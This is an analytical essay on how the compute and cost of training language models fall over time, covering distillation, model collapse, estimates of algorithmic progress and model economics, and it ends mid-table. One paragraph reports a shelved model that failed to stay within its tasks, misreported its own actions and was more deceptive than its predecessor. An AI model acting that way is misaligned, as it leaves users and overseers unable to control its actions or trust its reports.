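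Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist, makes this argument in *AI Cannibalism Can Be Good*. His main example is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that searched ahead in board games, trained on the moves its search had found, and repeated the process until it far surpassed human players. Ho's claim therefore holds when a student copies its teacher's normal answers, but not when the teacher can search for better answers and there is a reliable way to check them. The improvement then comes from the search and the checking, and distillation only preserves it.

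### Large models that developers held back

Meta has described Llama 4 Behemoth, a model it never released, as a teacher for a smaller model. Behemoth was still in training when Meta announced it in April 2025, with 288 billion active parameters and nearly 2 trillion in total. Llama 4 Maverick, which Meta released at the same time, has 17 billion active parameters. Meta said it distilled Maverick from Behemoth during pre-training, and that most of the predictions Maverick needed came from computation already required to train Behemoth. Meta did not publish a version of Maverick trained without a teacher, so nobody outside the company can tell how much Maverick gained from distillation.

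The evidence about Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Opus is contradictory. Anthropic promised to release this large model by the end of 2024, then removed the date from its website. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* quotes a report by SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, which claimed that Anthropic had finished training the model and that it performed well. According to SemiAnalysis, Anthropic kept the model private and used it to write training data and for reward modelling, which improved the mid-sized Claude 3.5 Sonnet "significantly".

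Prices make this account somewhat plausible. Anthropic charged $75 per million output tokens for the previous Opus and $15 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so few customers would have wanted the larger model if the smaller one could do nearly as well. But Bloomberg had reported that Claude 3.5 Opus was behind schedule, and The Information had reported that OpenAI's next large model, Orion, had improved less than expected. Understanding AI argues that both explanations could be true, since a company with a dramatically better model would have sold it at a high price. SemiAnalysis also hinted that OpenAI was keeping Orion private to train smaller models, but OpenAI released it two months later as GPT-4.5.

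In his January 2025 essay on DeepSeek, Dario Amodei denied that any larger or more expensive model had been involved in training Claude 3.5 Sonnet. He is in a position to know, and SemiAnalysis did not name its sources. Both accounts could still be true if he meant only the original version from June 2024, which fits the training dates in his essay. Claude 3.5 Opus could then have helped train the improved version released that October. Without confirmation from Anthropic, Claude 3.5 Opus is not a sound example of a large model that justified its cost by helping to train a smaller one.

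OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra for a different reason, concerns about its safety. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the company confirmed in September 2026 that it had cancelled the October release. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said that the model was not good enough at staying within the limits of its tasks or at telling users what it had done. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was also more deceptive than its predecessor.

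OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra less than two months after that, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). The short interval makes it likely that the new model started from GPT-6.1's weights, though this is unconfirmed. Epoch AI estimated that pre-training GPT-4.5 took at least 90 days, and OpenAI had paused training of its most capable systems for part of the interval. The faults Jain described also involve behaviour that developers normally shape during post-training. If OpenAI kept the base model, the cancelled release wasted some post-training but not the much larger investment in pre-training.

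### Distillation by competitors

A competitor can send a developer's model many questions and train its own model on the answers without the developer's permission. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax, a Chinese developer, had collected more than 13 million exchanges with Claude this way, more than DeepSeek or Moonshot had. The figure comes from Anthropic, which competes with all three.

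At 2,000 output tokens each, 13 million exchanges would contain 26 billion tokens. That is less than 0.2% of the text DeepSeek used to pre-train V3, so it could not replace pre-training. But it would be a very large collection for post-training, since DeepSeek began R1's training with only a few thousand examples of reasoning. At Claude 3.5 Sonnet's price of $15 per million output tokens, the answers would have cost about $390,000. By comparison, MiniMax spent $141 million on R&D compute in the year to September 2025. A competitor that buys a teacher's answers does not have to pay for the teacher's training or the experiments that preceded it.

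Denain and Wu looked for signs of this advantage in company accounts. A company that can copy others should need fewer experiments, so final training runs should make up more of its R&D compute. Final runs made up about 23% at MiniMax, compared with 10% at OpenAI in 2024 and 12% at Z.ai, another Chinese developer. But MiniMax's share falls to about 12% without its video models, and Z.ai, which is also behind the frontier, shows no clear difference from OpenAI. One of Z.ai's models, GLM-5, often identifies itself as Claude, which could result from distillation or from the many Claude answers on the public web. The accounts therefore provide little evidence of how much competitors save by distillation.

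### Model collapse

Training on text written by models can also make later models worse. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (Seddik, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes model collapse as a loss of performance when each new model trains on the output of earlier ones. Shumailov and colleagues introduced the term in 2023. Rare material disappears first. If a word makes up one in 10,000 tokens and a model writes 10,000 tokens for its successor to train on, the word has a 37% chance of not appearing. The successor can't learn a word it never sees, so no later model in the chain will use it.

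Seddik and colleagues prove that, in their statistical model of language, training only on synthetic text inevitably leads to collapse. Developers can avoid this by mixing in human text and keeping the amount of synthetic text below a threshold. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) also proves that collapse is inevitable when synthetic data completely replaces real data, but argues that keeping even 1% of real data changes the outcome.

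A simple calculation shows why keeping the human data matters so much. Suppose a model only estimates the average height of a population from a sample of people, then generates the same number of heights, scattered around its estimate, for the next model to learn from. Each new sample adds a random error with a variance (average squared size) of 1 unit. If each model learns only from the latest generated heights, the errors add up, and the variance after k generations is k. If each model learns from all the data so far, the kth sample is only 1/k of the total, so it adds only 1/k² to the variance. The variance is then 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64.

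| Generation | Invented data only | All data kept | Same amount of real data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.25 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.55 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 100 | 1.63 | 0.01 |

*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) found that model collapse no longer occurred when synthetic data accumulated alongside real data. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) calls this surprising, because the real data's share of the total shrinks towards zero as generations pass.

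*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) finds that collapse persists in mixtures of real and synthetic data unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero, and that larger models can suffer more. This seems to contradict the results above, but the paper compares each mixture with an equal amount of entirely real data, which corresponds to the last column of the table. By generation 10, the model that kept all its data has an error of 1.55. That is not runaway growth, but it is far worse than the 0.1 that ten times as much real data would have given. Much of the disagreement comes from differing definitions of model collapse. *Context Collapse* (2026) lists several in use, from any increase in error to progressive deterioration. Synthetic text that only copies a model's normal output is a poor substitute for more human text, but adding it to human text does not ruin later models.

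These results mostly concern unfiltered output, whereas developers filter theirs. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* leaves filtering by people to future work, so there is less direct evidence that filtering prevents collapse than that keeping human text does. The best evidence for filtering comes from practice. For example, DeepSeek selected correct answers from a model's output to train R1, which reasoned much better than its base model.

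Gwern argues that old outputs can be valuable in themselves. If a person picks the best of 1,024 answers, the choice contributes at most 10 bits of information that the model did not supply. Old outputs also let a new model reuse earlier compute. A chess program may examine millions of positions to find one move, and a language model trained on a record of its games can learn to play well without repeating the search. Gwern dismisses results on model collapse because no developer discards all its human text. That objection is fair for proofs that assume all human text is replaced, but not for *Strong Model Collapse*.

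The outputs of older models may preserve information that has otherwise been lost. Gwern notes that OpenAI deleted GPT-3's original training data to avoid lawsuits over copyrighted books. Text generated by GPT-3 may therefore contain traces of books that later models were never trained on.

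## How fast requirements fall across many models

A comparison of two models depends heavily on how efficient the older one was. DeepSeek-V3 needed about a tenth of Llama 3.1's training compute after five months, a rate that would give a 250-fold saving over a year. The 44-fold saving on AlexNet took seven years, or about 1.7-fold a year. To estimate a general rate, researchers therefore use as many models as they can. Most of their estimates for language models lie between 3-fold and 20-fold a year, with very wide uncertainty ranges.

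### Two methods

One method tracks the least training compute used to reach a fixed capability level. A researcher lists, in order of release, the models that reach the level and keeps only those that used less training compute than every earlier model on the list. The researcher then fits a line to the logarithm of their compute over time, and its slope gives the yearly rate of decline. The filtering often leaves only a handful of models.

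The other method is to fit an equation that relates compute, capability and date, as Erdil and Besiroglu did for ImageNet. *Algorithmic progress in language models*, the 2024 paper that treats parameters and data separately, applied this method to the losses of language models from 2012 to 2023. It found that the compute needed to reach a given loss fell by a factor of about 3 each year.

Test scores are harder to use than losses because most tests become too easy within a year or two. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got around this by putting 179 models and 38 tests on a single scale. They assumed that a model's score on a test follows an S-shaped curve, σ:

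score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, and α is how quickly scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty scores 50%. Tests can be linked if they have been run on some of the same models, even if no model has been run on all of them. On this scale, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 is at 1.60 and GPT-5 is at 2.65.

They then related capability to training compute, F:

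C = k ln F + b

Here k measures how much capability extra compute buys, and b measures the quality of the methods and data. To estimate k, the researchers looked at families of models that differ in compute but share a training recipe. Three generations of Meta's Llama models gave an average k of 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for the same capability therefore fell each year by a factor of

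exp(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

The result depends heavily on k, which comes from only 12 models. Using k from the first Llama family alone gives a 5-fold fall a year, and using k from the second gives 4-fold. Llama 3.1 has a smaller k because extra compute helped it less. With that k, better methods account for more of the general improvement, and the estimate rises to 20-fold. The researchers could not explain why Llama 3.1 differed.

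Other reasonable ways of analyzing the same scores change the estimate as much. Estimating k from all models with known compute gives a 2.7-fold fall in required compute per year. A regression on compute and date gives a 20-fold fall, and tracking the model that used the least compute at each level gives a median of 10-fold. Newer models usually have both more compute and better methods, so it is hard to tell from the data which of the two made them better.

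In Epoch AI's essay on software progress, Anson Ho acknowledges another weakness in the 2024 paper, which he co-wrote. The paper's equation makes methods depend only on the date, as if all developers were equally good at any moment. The economist Parker Whitfill has argued that this could bias the estimated rate in either direction, and that true growth might be as much as nine times slower.

### The estimates compared

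Ho's essay also lists a 2025 estimate by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker and another by Aaron Scher. Two other recent estimates come from experiments instead of records of released models. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained old and new model designs side by side. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, combined old and new designs with old and new collections of text.

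| Estimate | Data and period | Fall in compute per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Losses, 2012–2023 | 3× | 1.5–64× (95%) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025: equation | Test scores and Llama families | 6× | 1–50× across families |
| The same paper: cheapest models | Test scores, ten capability levels | 10× (median) | 2–400× across levels |
| The same paper: regression | Test scores | 20× | 7–40× (95%) |
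| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | Statistical model, mostly pre-training | 3× | 2–40× (95%) |
| Scher, 2025: median level | Artificial Analysis scores, 2023–2025 | 16× | 2–30,000× across levels |
| Scher, 2025: weighted mean | As above | About 60× | As above |
| Scher's overall judgement, 2025 | His results and earlier work | 20× | 2–200× (80%) |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Small experiments, extrapolated over 2012–2023 | 2.1× | Very sensitive to assumptions |
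| Ho's judgement, February 2026 | All training, including post-training | 10× | 2–50× (80%) |
| Patel and Han | Small experiments, methods and text of 2019–2025 | 1.57× | 1.49–1.65× (one standard deviation) |

After three years, a level of capability that once took 1,000 units of compute would take 37 units if requirements fell 3-fold a year, and 1 unit if they fell 10-fold a year.

The estimates disagree partly because they include different things. The 2024 paper covers only pre-training and measures loss. The estimates based on recent test scores also include some gains from post-training, such as the one-off gain from reasoning, which Ho and Berg put at about tenfold. Ho's judgement of 10-fold is higher than most of the formal estimates partly because there is too little public data on post-training compute to measure post-training progress properly. He calls the evidence "pretty shoddy"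 and expects his number to change.

Training aimed at popular tests could also inflate the rates based on scores. Ho and colleagues checked for this by comparing tests whose results developers had publicised with other tests. Models' estimated capability was 0.12 units higher on the publicised tests, or about a fifth of a year's progress at the frontier. The difference could easily have arisen by chance.

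### Scher's calculation at one level

Scher took compute estimates from Epoch AI and capability scores from Artificial Analysis's index, which then averaged ten tests. GPT-4 was the first model in his data to score at least 20, with 21.5 in March 2023. By September 2025, 51 models with reasonably reliable compute estimates had scored at least 20. Eight of them, counting GPT-4, had used less compute than all the earlier models in that group.

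The line through those eight models falls by 0.934 powers of ten a year:

10^0.934 = 8.6-fold a year

That is a total fall of about 150-fold over the 28 months from the first model to the last. Scher repeated the calculation eight times, leaving out a different record-holder each time, and the rate varied between about 8-fold and 33-fold.

He did the same for 12 levels in all, and the results at eight of them show how widely the rates vary:

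| Minimum score | Models that reached it | Models on the line | Time covered | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 67 | 3 | 13 months | 70× |
| 15 | 57 | 6 | 28 months | 11× |
| 20 | 51 | 8 | 28 months | 8.6× |
| 25 | 39 | 7 | 12 months | 210× |
| 30 | 31 | 5 | 9 months | 17× |
| 40 | 22 | 6 | 8 months | 17× |
| 45 | 15 | 6 | 7 months | 30,000× |
| 50 | 10 | 2 | 1 month | 2.1× |

The line for level 20 is probably the most trustworthy. It has the most models, covers more than two years, and starts in the right place. The lines for levels 5, 10 and 15 also start with GPT-4, but only because the data contain hardly any weaker models from before 2023. An earlier, cheaper model may well have reached those lower scores first, in which case their lines start too high.

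### Why some levels give absurd rates

A yearly rate based on a few months of data exaggerates the effect of anything unusual in those months. The first model on the line for level 45 is xAI's Grok 3, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level about a week later with roughly a tenth of the estimated compute. The gap arose because xAI used far more compute than Anthropic needed for the same score, not because methods improved tenfold in a week. The fitted line falls about 330-fold in seven months, which extrapolates to 30,000-fold over a full year.

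In an even clearer example from Ho and colleagues, GPT-5 matched Grok 4 a month later with about a fifth of the compute. If that reduction repeated every month, the compute required would fall by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million, in a year. Scher's own figures reach 10¹⁶ when he includes Grok 4 and other models with uncertain compute estimates.

Levels with few models on the line have a similar problem. Level 10 has only three, and the rate fell to 1.15-fold or rose to ten million-fold depending on which of them Scher left out.

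Scher reduced the influence of such levels by taking a weighted average of the slopes, which produced his figure of about 60-fold. That average still depends heavily on level 45, without which his published slopes and weights give about 25-fold. The median of 16-fold changes much less when a single level is removed, so it is the better summary.

### The critics and the reruns

One critic objected that Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3 drove the result, because their developers had used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods. The critic suggested separate estimates for catching up with inefficient developers and with efficient ones. Scher reran the analysis without the two models. The weighted mean fell from 57-fold to 44-fold, and the median stayed at 16-fold. The critic accepted that the original objection was wrong but thought the mean had still changed a lot from removing only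 two models.

Another reader questioned older models' scores, some of which Artificial Analysis had estimated without explaining how. Starting the analysis in July 2024, when most scores came from the company's own tests, gave a median of 17-fold and a weighted mean of about 70-fold. Using only the most reliable compute estimates gave a median of 13-fold and a weighted mean of 47-fold.

Rerunning the analysis cannot answer some objections. Scher left out o1 and other models without good compute estimates. He noted that o1 would have reached Grok 3's level first and had plausibly used less compute, in which case the line at that level should start lower and fall less steeply. The critic agreed that this was a weakness but expected such omissions to usually make the estimated rate too low. Artificial Analysis's index also includes newer kinds of tests, such as using software tools, that nobody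 trained models for in 2023. Many later models reason at length before answering, so they save training compute partly by using more compute for each answer.

The critic concluded that Scher's figures were probably too high, but agreed that 3-fold a year was too low for catching up on test scores. Scher had never presented 60-fold as his own expectation.

### The forecast for September 2026

The two then made predictions that could be compared with events. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, an experimental version of V3.2 released on 29 September 2025, scored 65.9 on the index. Epoch AI put its training compute at 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Each of them predicted the training compute of the cheapest model to score 65 or more a year later:

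| | Central forecast (FLOP) | 80% range (FLOP) | Fall from 3.8 × 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher | 1.9 × 10²³ | 1.9 × 10²² to 1.9 × 10²⁴ | 20× |
| The critic | 3 × 10²³ | 6 × 10²² to 1 × 10²⁴ | 13× |

Both central forecasts are close to the compute OpenAI used for GPT-3. The two forecasters disagreed much less about the coming year than about the method.

The date has passed, but the forecast cannot be settled as written because the score of 65 comes from an older version of the index. Artificial Analysis (September 2026) changed the tests again in *Announcing the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v4.3*. Later that month, the highest-scoring model on the index, Claude Opus 5.5, had 58, so no model reached 65 on the current scale. A fair check would have to either run the old tests on new models or use DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp's score on the new index as the target. It would also need compute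 estimates for the small models of 2026.

DeepSeek-V4-Flash beat V3.2 on most tests of the base models, using about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP of pre-training compute. That is above both forecast ranges, but the forecast is for whichever developer's model needs the least compute, so V4-Flash sets only a weak upper limit on the compute needed to match V3.2.

### Gains that grow with the training run

Averages over many models don't show which inventions produced the savings. According to Gundlach and colleagues, the 2024 paper implies a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. To find out where the gain came from, they trained small Transformers, changed one component at a time, and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same loss. Most of the newer components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 2.

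Improvements also overlapped. The gains measured separately, including the gain from replacing an older design called the LSTM with the Transformer, multiply to 21.7-fold, but the improvements together gave only a 7.9-fold gain. Including estimates from other research for mixture-of-experts designs, better training text and better tokenizers brings the total to about 76-fold, which is still nearly 300 times too small.

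The size of the training runs accounts for much of the missing gain. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and carries forward a summary of what it has read, while a Transformer can look back at every earlier token directly. The researchers trained both designs at many sizes and found that the loss above its minimum fell with compute, C, as follows:

LSTM: C^(−0.067)

Transformer: C^(−0.093)

Ten times as much compute therefore lowers a Transformer's remaining loss by a factor of 10^0.093. For an LSTM to improve as much, it needs

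10^(0.093 / 0.067) ≈ 24 times as much compute

The Transformer's advantage grows about 2.4-fold each time its compute increases tenfold. The advantage was 7.9-fold at a loss that a Transformer reaches with about 10¹⁵ FLOP, and 29-fold at a lower loss. Extrapolating to the larger training runs of 2017 gives an advantage of about 77-fold.

The other change that mattered more at larger scale was the Chinchilla rebalancing of parameters and text. At 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the researchers' figure for a typical notable model of 2023, the total gain divides as follows:

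| Change | Gain | Share of total, on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352× | 72% |
| Chinchilla rebalancing | 3.7× | 16% |
| All others, including mixture-of-experts | 2.6× | 12% |
| Together | About 3,360× | 100% |

These figures come from a revised version of the paper. Ho's essay describes an earlier version, in which the gain was 6.3-fold at 10¹⁵ FLOP, 26-fold at 3 × 10¹⁶, and over 20,000-fold at 10²³. The small-scale results hardly changed between versions, and part of the difference at the largest scale comes from the larger compute budget.

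The totals at the top are extrapolations in both versions. The largest Transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and the calculation extends its trend across roughly five powers of ten. If the gap between the two exponents were a quarter smaller, the total would be 485-fold; if it were a quarter larger, the total would be 35,860-fold. Those figures assume the trend lines are right at 10¹⁶ FLOP, and without that assumption the range widens to between 17-fold and 2.16 million-fold. The experiments are good evidence that the Transformer's advantage grows with scale, at least among small models, but they don't reliably show how large it had become by 2023.

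Gundlach and colleagues also point out that the rate of progress depends on which older method is used for comparison. Suppose a developer trains the same kind of mixture-of-experts Transformer every year, with a growing budget and no new ideas. Its efficiency gain over LSTMs rises by about 63% a year, because the Transformer's advantage increases with the size of the training run. Its gain over ordinary Transformers stays at 2-fold, so by that comparison there is no progress.

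A reader of *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* doubted that this explains the 2024 estimate, because the data behind it include models of many sizes from many dates. If later models did no better than earlier ones with the same compute, the equation should show no progress. This argument is right in principle, but the reader also admitted that the results are very noisy because size and date rise together so closely in the data.

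Scale cannot explain Scher's results in the same way. Every model he used dates from 2023 or later, when developers had already adopted the Transformer and knew about the Chinchilla rebalancing. They still reached GPT-4's level with about 150 times less compute two years later, so most of that saving must have come from something else.

### Better text or better methods

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that better data accounts for most of the gains left over after compute. He thinks forecasters mislead people by calling all of these gains "algorithmic progress". Developers used to train on raw web pages, but they now use heavily filtered text, much of it written by other models and aimed at the tasks they care about. To show how much money goes into data, he cites Surge AI, a training data supplier that had more than $1 billion in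 revenue.

Ho finds this persuasive because model designs have changed so little. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so at 10-fold a year DeepSeek-V3 should be about a million times more efficient. Mixture-of-experts layers and new forms of attention are not enough to explain a gain that large. He isn't convinced that better data explains all of it either, because some studies tried to exclude distilled models and still found rapid progress.

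Patel and Han tested the two explanations directly. They took a published training recipe and a public text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025, starting with GPT-2's recipe and a copy of its training text. They trained models on combinations of recipe and text collection with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP and compared their scores on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice.

| Change from 2019 to 2025 | Total gain | Gain per year |
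|---|---|---|
| Better text | 12.0× | 1.51× |
| Better recipes | 3.7× | 1.24× |
| Both together | About 15× | 1.57× |

The separate gains would multiply to 44-fold, but the two improvements together gave only about 15-fold, so the gains evidently overlap a lot when measured in compute. Patel and Han describe them as mostly independent because adding a fixed number of points for each recipe and each text collection explains 88% of the variation in scores.

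Their result seems to conflict with that of Gundlach and colleagues, who judged that better text accounted for at most about a 3-fold gain. Much of the difference comes from what the two studies measured. Text filtered for educational content can raise exam scores a great deal while barely improving a model's predictions of ordinary web pages. Methods will therefore appear to account for most of the gain when a study measures loss on ordinary text, and data will appear to account for more of it when a study uses exam questions. Patel and Han agree that programming tests, for instance, would have produced very different numbers.

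Results from small models may also overstate the value of filtering. A small model benefits from carefully selected text, but a large one needs so much text that strict filtering would mean training it on the same pages many times. Patel and Han add that new recipes achieved more than the compute savings show. Many recipes keep large runs stable or make them fit on the available machines, which doesn't help a model trained with only 10¹⁹ FLOP.

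### Dividing up the total

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, revised in February 2026, separates five kinds of improvement:

- Changes to the core learning method, apart from the Transformer and the Chinchilla rebalancing, have brought less than 10-fold since 2018, or about 30% a year.
- Techniques for handling long texts are important, but the essay does not put a number on them.
- Tuning software to particular chips might save 20-fold over a careless first attempt and 3-fold over a decent one. It has a ceiling, since no chip can be more than 100% busy.
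- Better data includes experts' writing and distillation, and its value is unknown.
- Reasoning, training on human feedback and the use of images add abilities that the essay does not think efficiency can describe.

The author, who has no experience of training language models, checks this account against nanochat's 600-fold saving over GPT-2. He suggests that cheaper hardware contributed a factor of 6, learning methods 5, tuning 2.5 and data 8. He chose these factors to multiply to 600, so they show only that the account is possible. The hardware factor is close to the 5.4-fold rise in arithmetic per dollar calculated from chip specifications. The factors for methods and data together imply a 40-fold reduction in operations, compared with a reduction of about 21-fold if OpenAI trained GPT-2 on 100 billion tokens.

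The essay also rejects Dario Amodei's estimate of 4-fold a year, which its author takes to imply a gain of at least 3,000-fold over seven years. He suspects double counting. Suppose a company buys more chips and the share of time they spend on useful work drops from 60% to 40%. If its engineers then restore it to 60%, the company may record a 1.5-fold gain in efficiency, but an outsider who has already counted the new chips would see none. The objection is weaker if Amodei meant only the current rate, as several readers thought. Amodei had written that progress had probably sped up since 2020.

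Other readers thought the essay undercounted new methods. One listed more than a dozen techniques in DeepSeek's and Moonshot's models that Gundlach and colleagues had not tested, including the Muon optimizer. One of those researchers replied that their paper covered only innovations up to early 2023. The reader who listed the techniques also thought the essay's figure for software tuning was too high, since large training runs from 2019 to 2025 all ran at 30% to 55% of their chips' maximum speed.

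That reader also compared three families of models. DeepMind's Gopher models, from 2021, matched two families from 2023 on a common-sense test while using about a tenth of the compute. The reader attributed this to a large improvement in method that no published paper explains. The essay's author replied that DeepMind had also trained on about 20 times as much text from books. Either way, the older models were more efficient, which contradicts the assumption that all developers have equally good methods at any given date.

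Another reader argued that reasoning does belong in the total, because a smaller model that reasons can match a larger one that doesn't. This reduces the training compute needed for a given test score, just as other improvements do. The reader also thought that data and methods can't always be separated, since practice problems with checkable answers were of little use until developers had a way to train on them.

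### If compute grows more slowly

These explanations have different implications if training budgets start to grow more slowly. If most gains come from a few methods that work better at larger scale, as Gundlach and colleagues think, then efficiency gains measured against the old methods depend on growing budgets. Their estimate of 63% a year assumes that compute grows 4.1-fold a year. If compute grew 1.5-fold a year, the same relationship would give about 15%.

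That mainly concerns the frontier. Training larger Transformers does not reduce the resources needed to reach a capability level that a Transformer has already reached. Slower growth in compute would still indirectly affect how fast those requirements fall, because researchers need large experiments to find new methods. Ho cites Alex Paino, who worked on GPT-4.5's pre-training and has said that many ideas look good at small scale but fail at large scale.

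If better data is the main cause, requirements can keep falling without larger budgets, but perhaps not for long. Most of the collections Patel and Han tested come from the same archive of web pages, and filtering a fixed archive can improve the data only so much. Text written by models might remove this limit, though Patel and Han did not test it. A post sharing Millidge's essay predicts slower progress once developers run out of data, between 2028 and 2031. However, researchers can use small models to test new ways of selecting text, so AI systems that run experiments might speed up this work.

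Distillation would also continue for a while. Developers could keep training small models on the answers of the best existing ones until the small models performed nearly as well. After that, developers would need better models to distill, which have so far usually required more compute. The compute needed to match existing models would therefore probably keep falling for some time after budgets levelled off, but the best models would improve more slowly.

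### Prices

The prices customers pay to use models have fallen even faster than most estimates of the fall in training compute requirements. In Scher's data, the lowest price per token at a given score fell 37-fold a year at the median level. OpenAI has given 40-fold a year as a reasonable estimate, and Epoch AI found yearly declines of 9-fold, 40-fold and 900-fold at three levels of capability.

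The price of a token is a poor measure of the cost of a task, because newer models write more tokens. *The Price of Progress* multiplies the token price by the number of tokens used to get the price of running a whole benchmark, and finds that the price of a given score fell 5- to 10-fold a year. Part of that fall comes from cheaper chips and from companies cutting their profit margins when competitors appear, rather than from better models. To remove the effect of margins, the paper looks only at open models, which any company can host. After also adjusting for cheaper chips, it finds that the price fell about 3-fold a year.

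Even that figure can differ from the rate for training compute, because over-training and reasoning each exchange one kind of compute for the other.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* attributes most of the 3-fold fall to distillation. A reader objected that distillation should help only once, when developers first adopt it. The author replied that the models being distilled keep improving. In an invented example, a developer might need 100 billion parameters to reach a certain score by distilling one year's best model, but only 40 billion by distilling the next year's. This explanation is plausible, but the essay doesn't directly measure distillation's share.

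Two of Alibaba's models show that training compute can fall while the cost of running a model rises. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and scored higher on Artificial Analysis's index. Scher estimated its training compute at 7.8 × 10²³ FLOP, compared with 8.6 × 10²⁴ for the older model, an 11-fold reduction. But the new model reasoned before answering and generated about 60 million tokens to complete the index's tests, while the old one generated 8.5 million. At typical prices, running the tests cost about $38 with the new model and $3.40 with the old one.

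## Whether the money spent on replaced models is wasted

Critics of AI spending argue that large models lose their value before they can earn back their cost. François Chollet, who created the ARC reasoning tests, has compared them to "very expensive sandcastles". David Ha, a co-founder of the Japanese company Sakana AI, has called them the "fastest depreciating asset". Epoch AI calculates that the median model to take first place on its capability index stays there for about seven weeks.

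Falling training costs strengthen the charge that money spent on replaced models is wasted. Suppose a developer spends $100 million on a final training run. A year later, a competitor could make an equally good model for $33 million if requirements fall 3-fold a year, or for $10 million if they fall 10-fold. At those rates, an equally good model would cost $86 million or $73 million after only seven weeks. The developer also often can't reuse its old weights in a new design, so the next model's weights start as random numbers.

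However, a developer can keep earning money from a model after it loses first place. GPT-4 was still in OpenAI's API three years after its release. A new version number also doesn't always mean new pre-training. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). That was only about ten weeks after Fable 5.1, and the new model may have reused much of the earlier one's training. Seven weeks at the top is therefore a poor measure of a model's useful life. Whether the money was wasted depends more on what the developer earns and learns from a model before retiring it.

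### The claim that each model pays for itself

*Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026) notes that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic have both suggested that their companies' models are profitable. On this view, running a model brings in enough money to cover the cost of developing it, but the company still loses money each year because it is spending far more on the next model.

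The invented example below shows how this could happen. Each model earns twice its development cost in the year after its release and costs three times as much to develop as the one before.

| Year | Earned from last year's model | Spent on the next model | Company's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | $1 billion | −$1 billion |
| 2 | $2 billion | $3 billion | −$1 billion |
| 3 | $6 billion | $9 billion | −$3 billion |
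| 4 | $18 billion | $27 billion | −$9 billion |

The losses grow even though every model brings in twice what it cost. If the company had kept its spending at $9 billion in year 4, it would have made a profit of $9 billion.

More generally, suppose that each model earns *m* times its cost, after the expense of running it, and that each new model costs *g* times as much as the last. The company's result for the year is then

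(m − g) × cost of the last model

It loses money whenever *g* is larger than *m*. The models fail to repay their costs only if *m* is below 1, so an annual loss doesn't show that they failed to do so.

### GPT-5's four months

To estimate *m* for GPT-5, Sevilla and colleagues used press reports about OpenAI's finances. OpenAI doesn't publish revenue for individual models, so they counted all of the company's revenue between GPT-5's release on 7 August 2025 and the release of GPT-5.2 on 11 December. Monthly revenue first passed $1 billion in July and was about $1.7 billion by the end of the year, so they assumed an average of about $1.5 billion a month.

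OpenAI had $13.1 billion in revenue in 2025 and reportedly kept 33% of it after paying for inference compute, the compute used to run models for users. That implies that it spent about $8.8 billion on inference compute that year. Dividing this spending in proportion to revenue gives $4.1 billion for GPT-5's four months, and other computing equipment adds $0.2 billion. The figures below are from the revised estimate of March 2026.

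| | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Revenue | 6.1 |
| Inference compute and related equipment | −4.3 |
| **Gross profit** | **1.8** |
| Staff, excluding R&D | −1.2 |
| Sales and marketing | −0.5 |
| Legal, office and administrative costs | −0.2 |
| **Result before R&D** | **−0.1** |

The gross profit of about $2 billion is 30% of revenue, with a 90% confidence interval of 25% to 45%. After other running costs, OpenAI roughly broke even. It also owed Microsoft a reported 20% of its revenue.

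R&D cost much more than the gross profit. By the same estimate, OpenAI spent about $15 billion on R&D in 2025, including about $5 billion in the four months between the releases of o3, its previous reasoning model, and GPT-5. On these figures, GPT-5 earned back 40 cents of each dollar spent on R&D in those four months, so *m* was 0.4. At the same rate of profit, it would have needed ten months to recover the full $5 billion, but Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken it within three.

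OpenAI also used 40–50% of its inference compute to serve people who paid nothing. If it had served only paying customers and lost none of them, its gross profit would have been nearly $4 billion, still less than $5 billion. The assumption that it would have kept them all is generous, because free access is the main way OpenAI attracts people who later pay.

The result depends heavily on the $5 billion, which Sevilla and colleagues offer only as an illustration. Some of the R&D in those four months must have gone into later products, and some of what OpenAI learned from GPT-5 will help it build future models. But GPT-5 also relied on research from before April, such as the work on reasoning behind o1 and o3. Different ways of charging for all this give very different answers:

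| R&D charged to GPT-5 | Amount | Gross profit per dollar of R&D |
|---|---|---|
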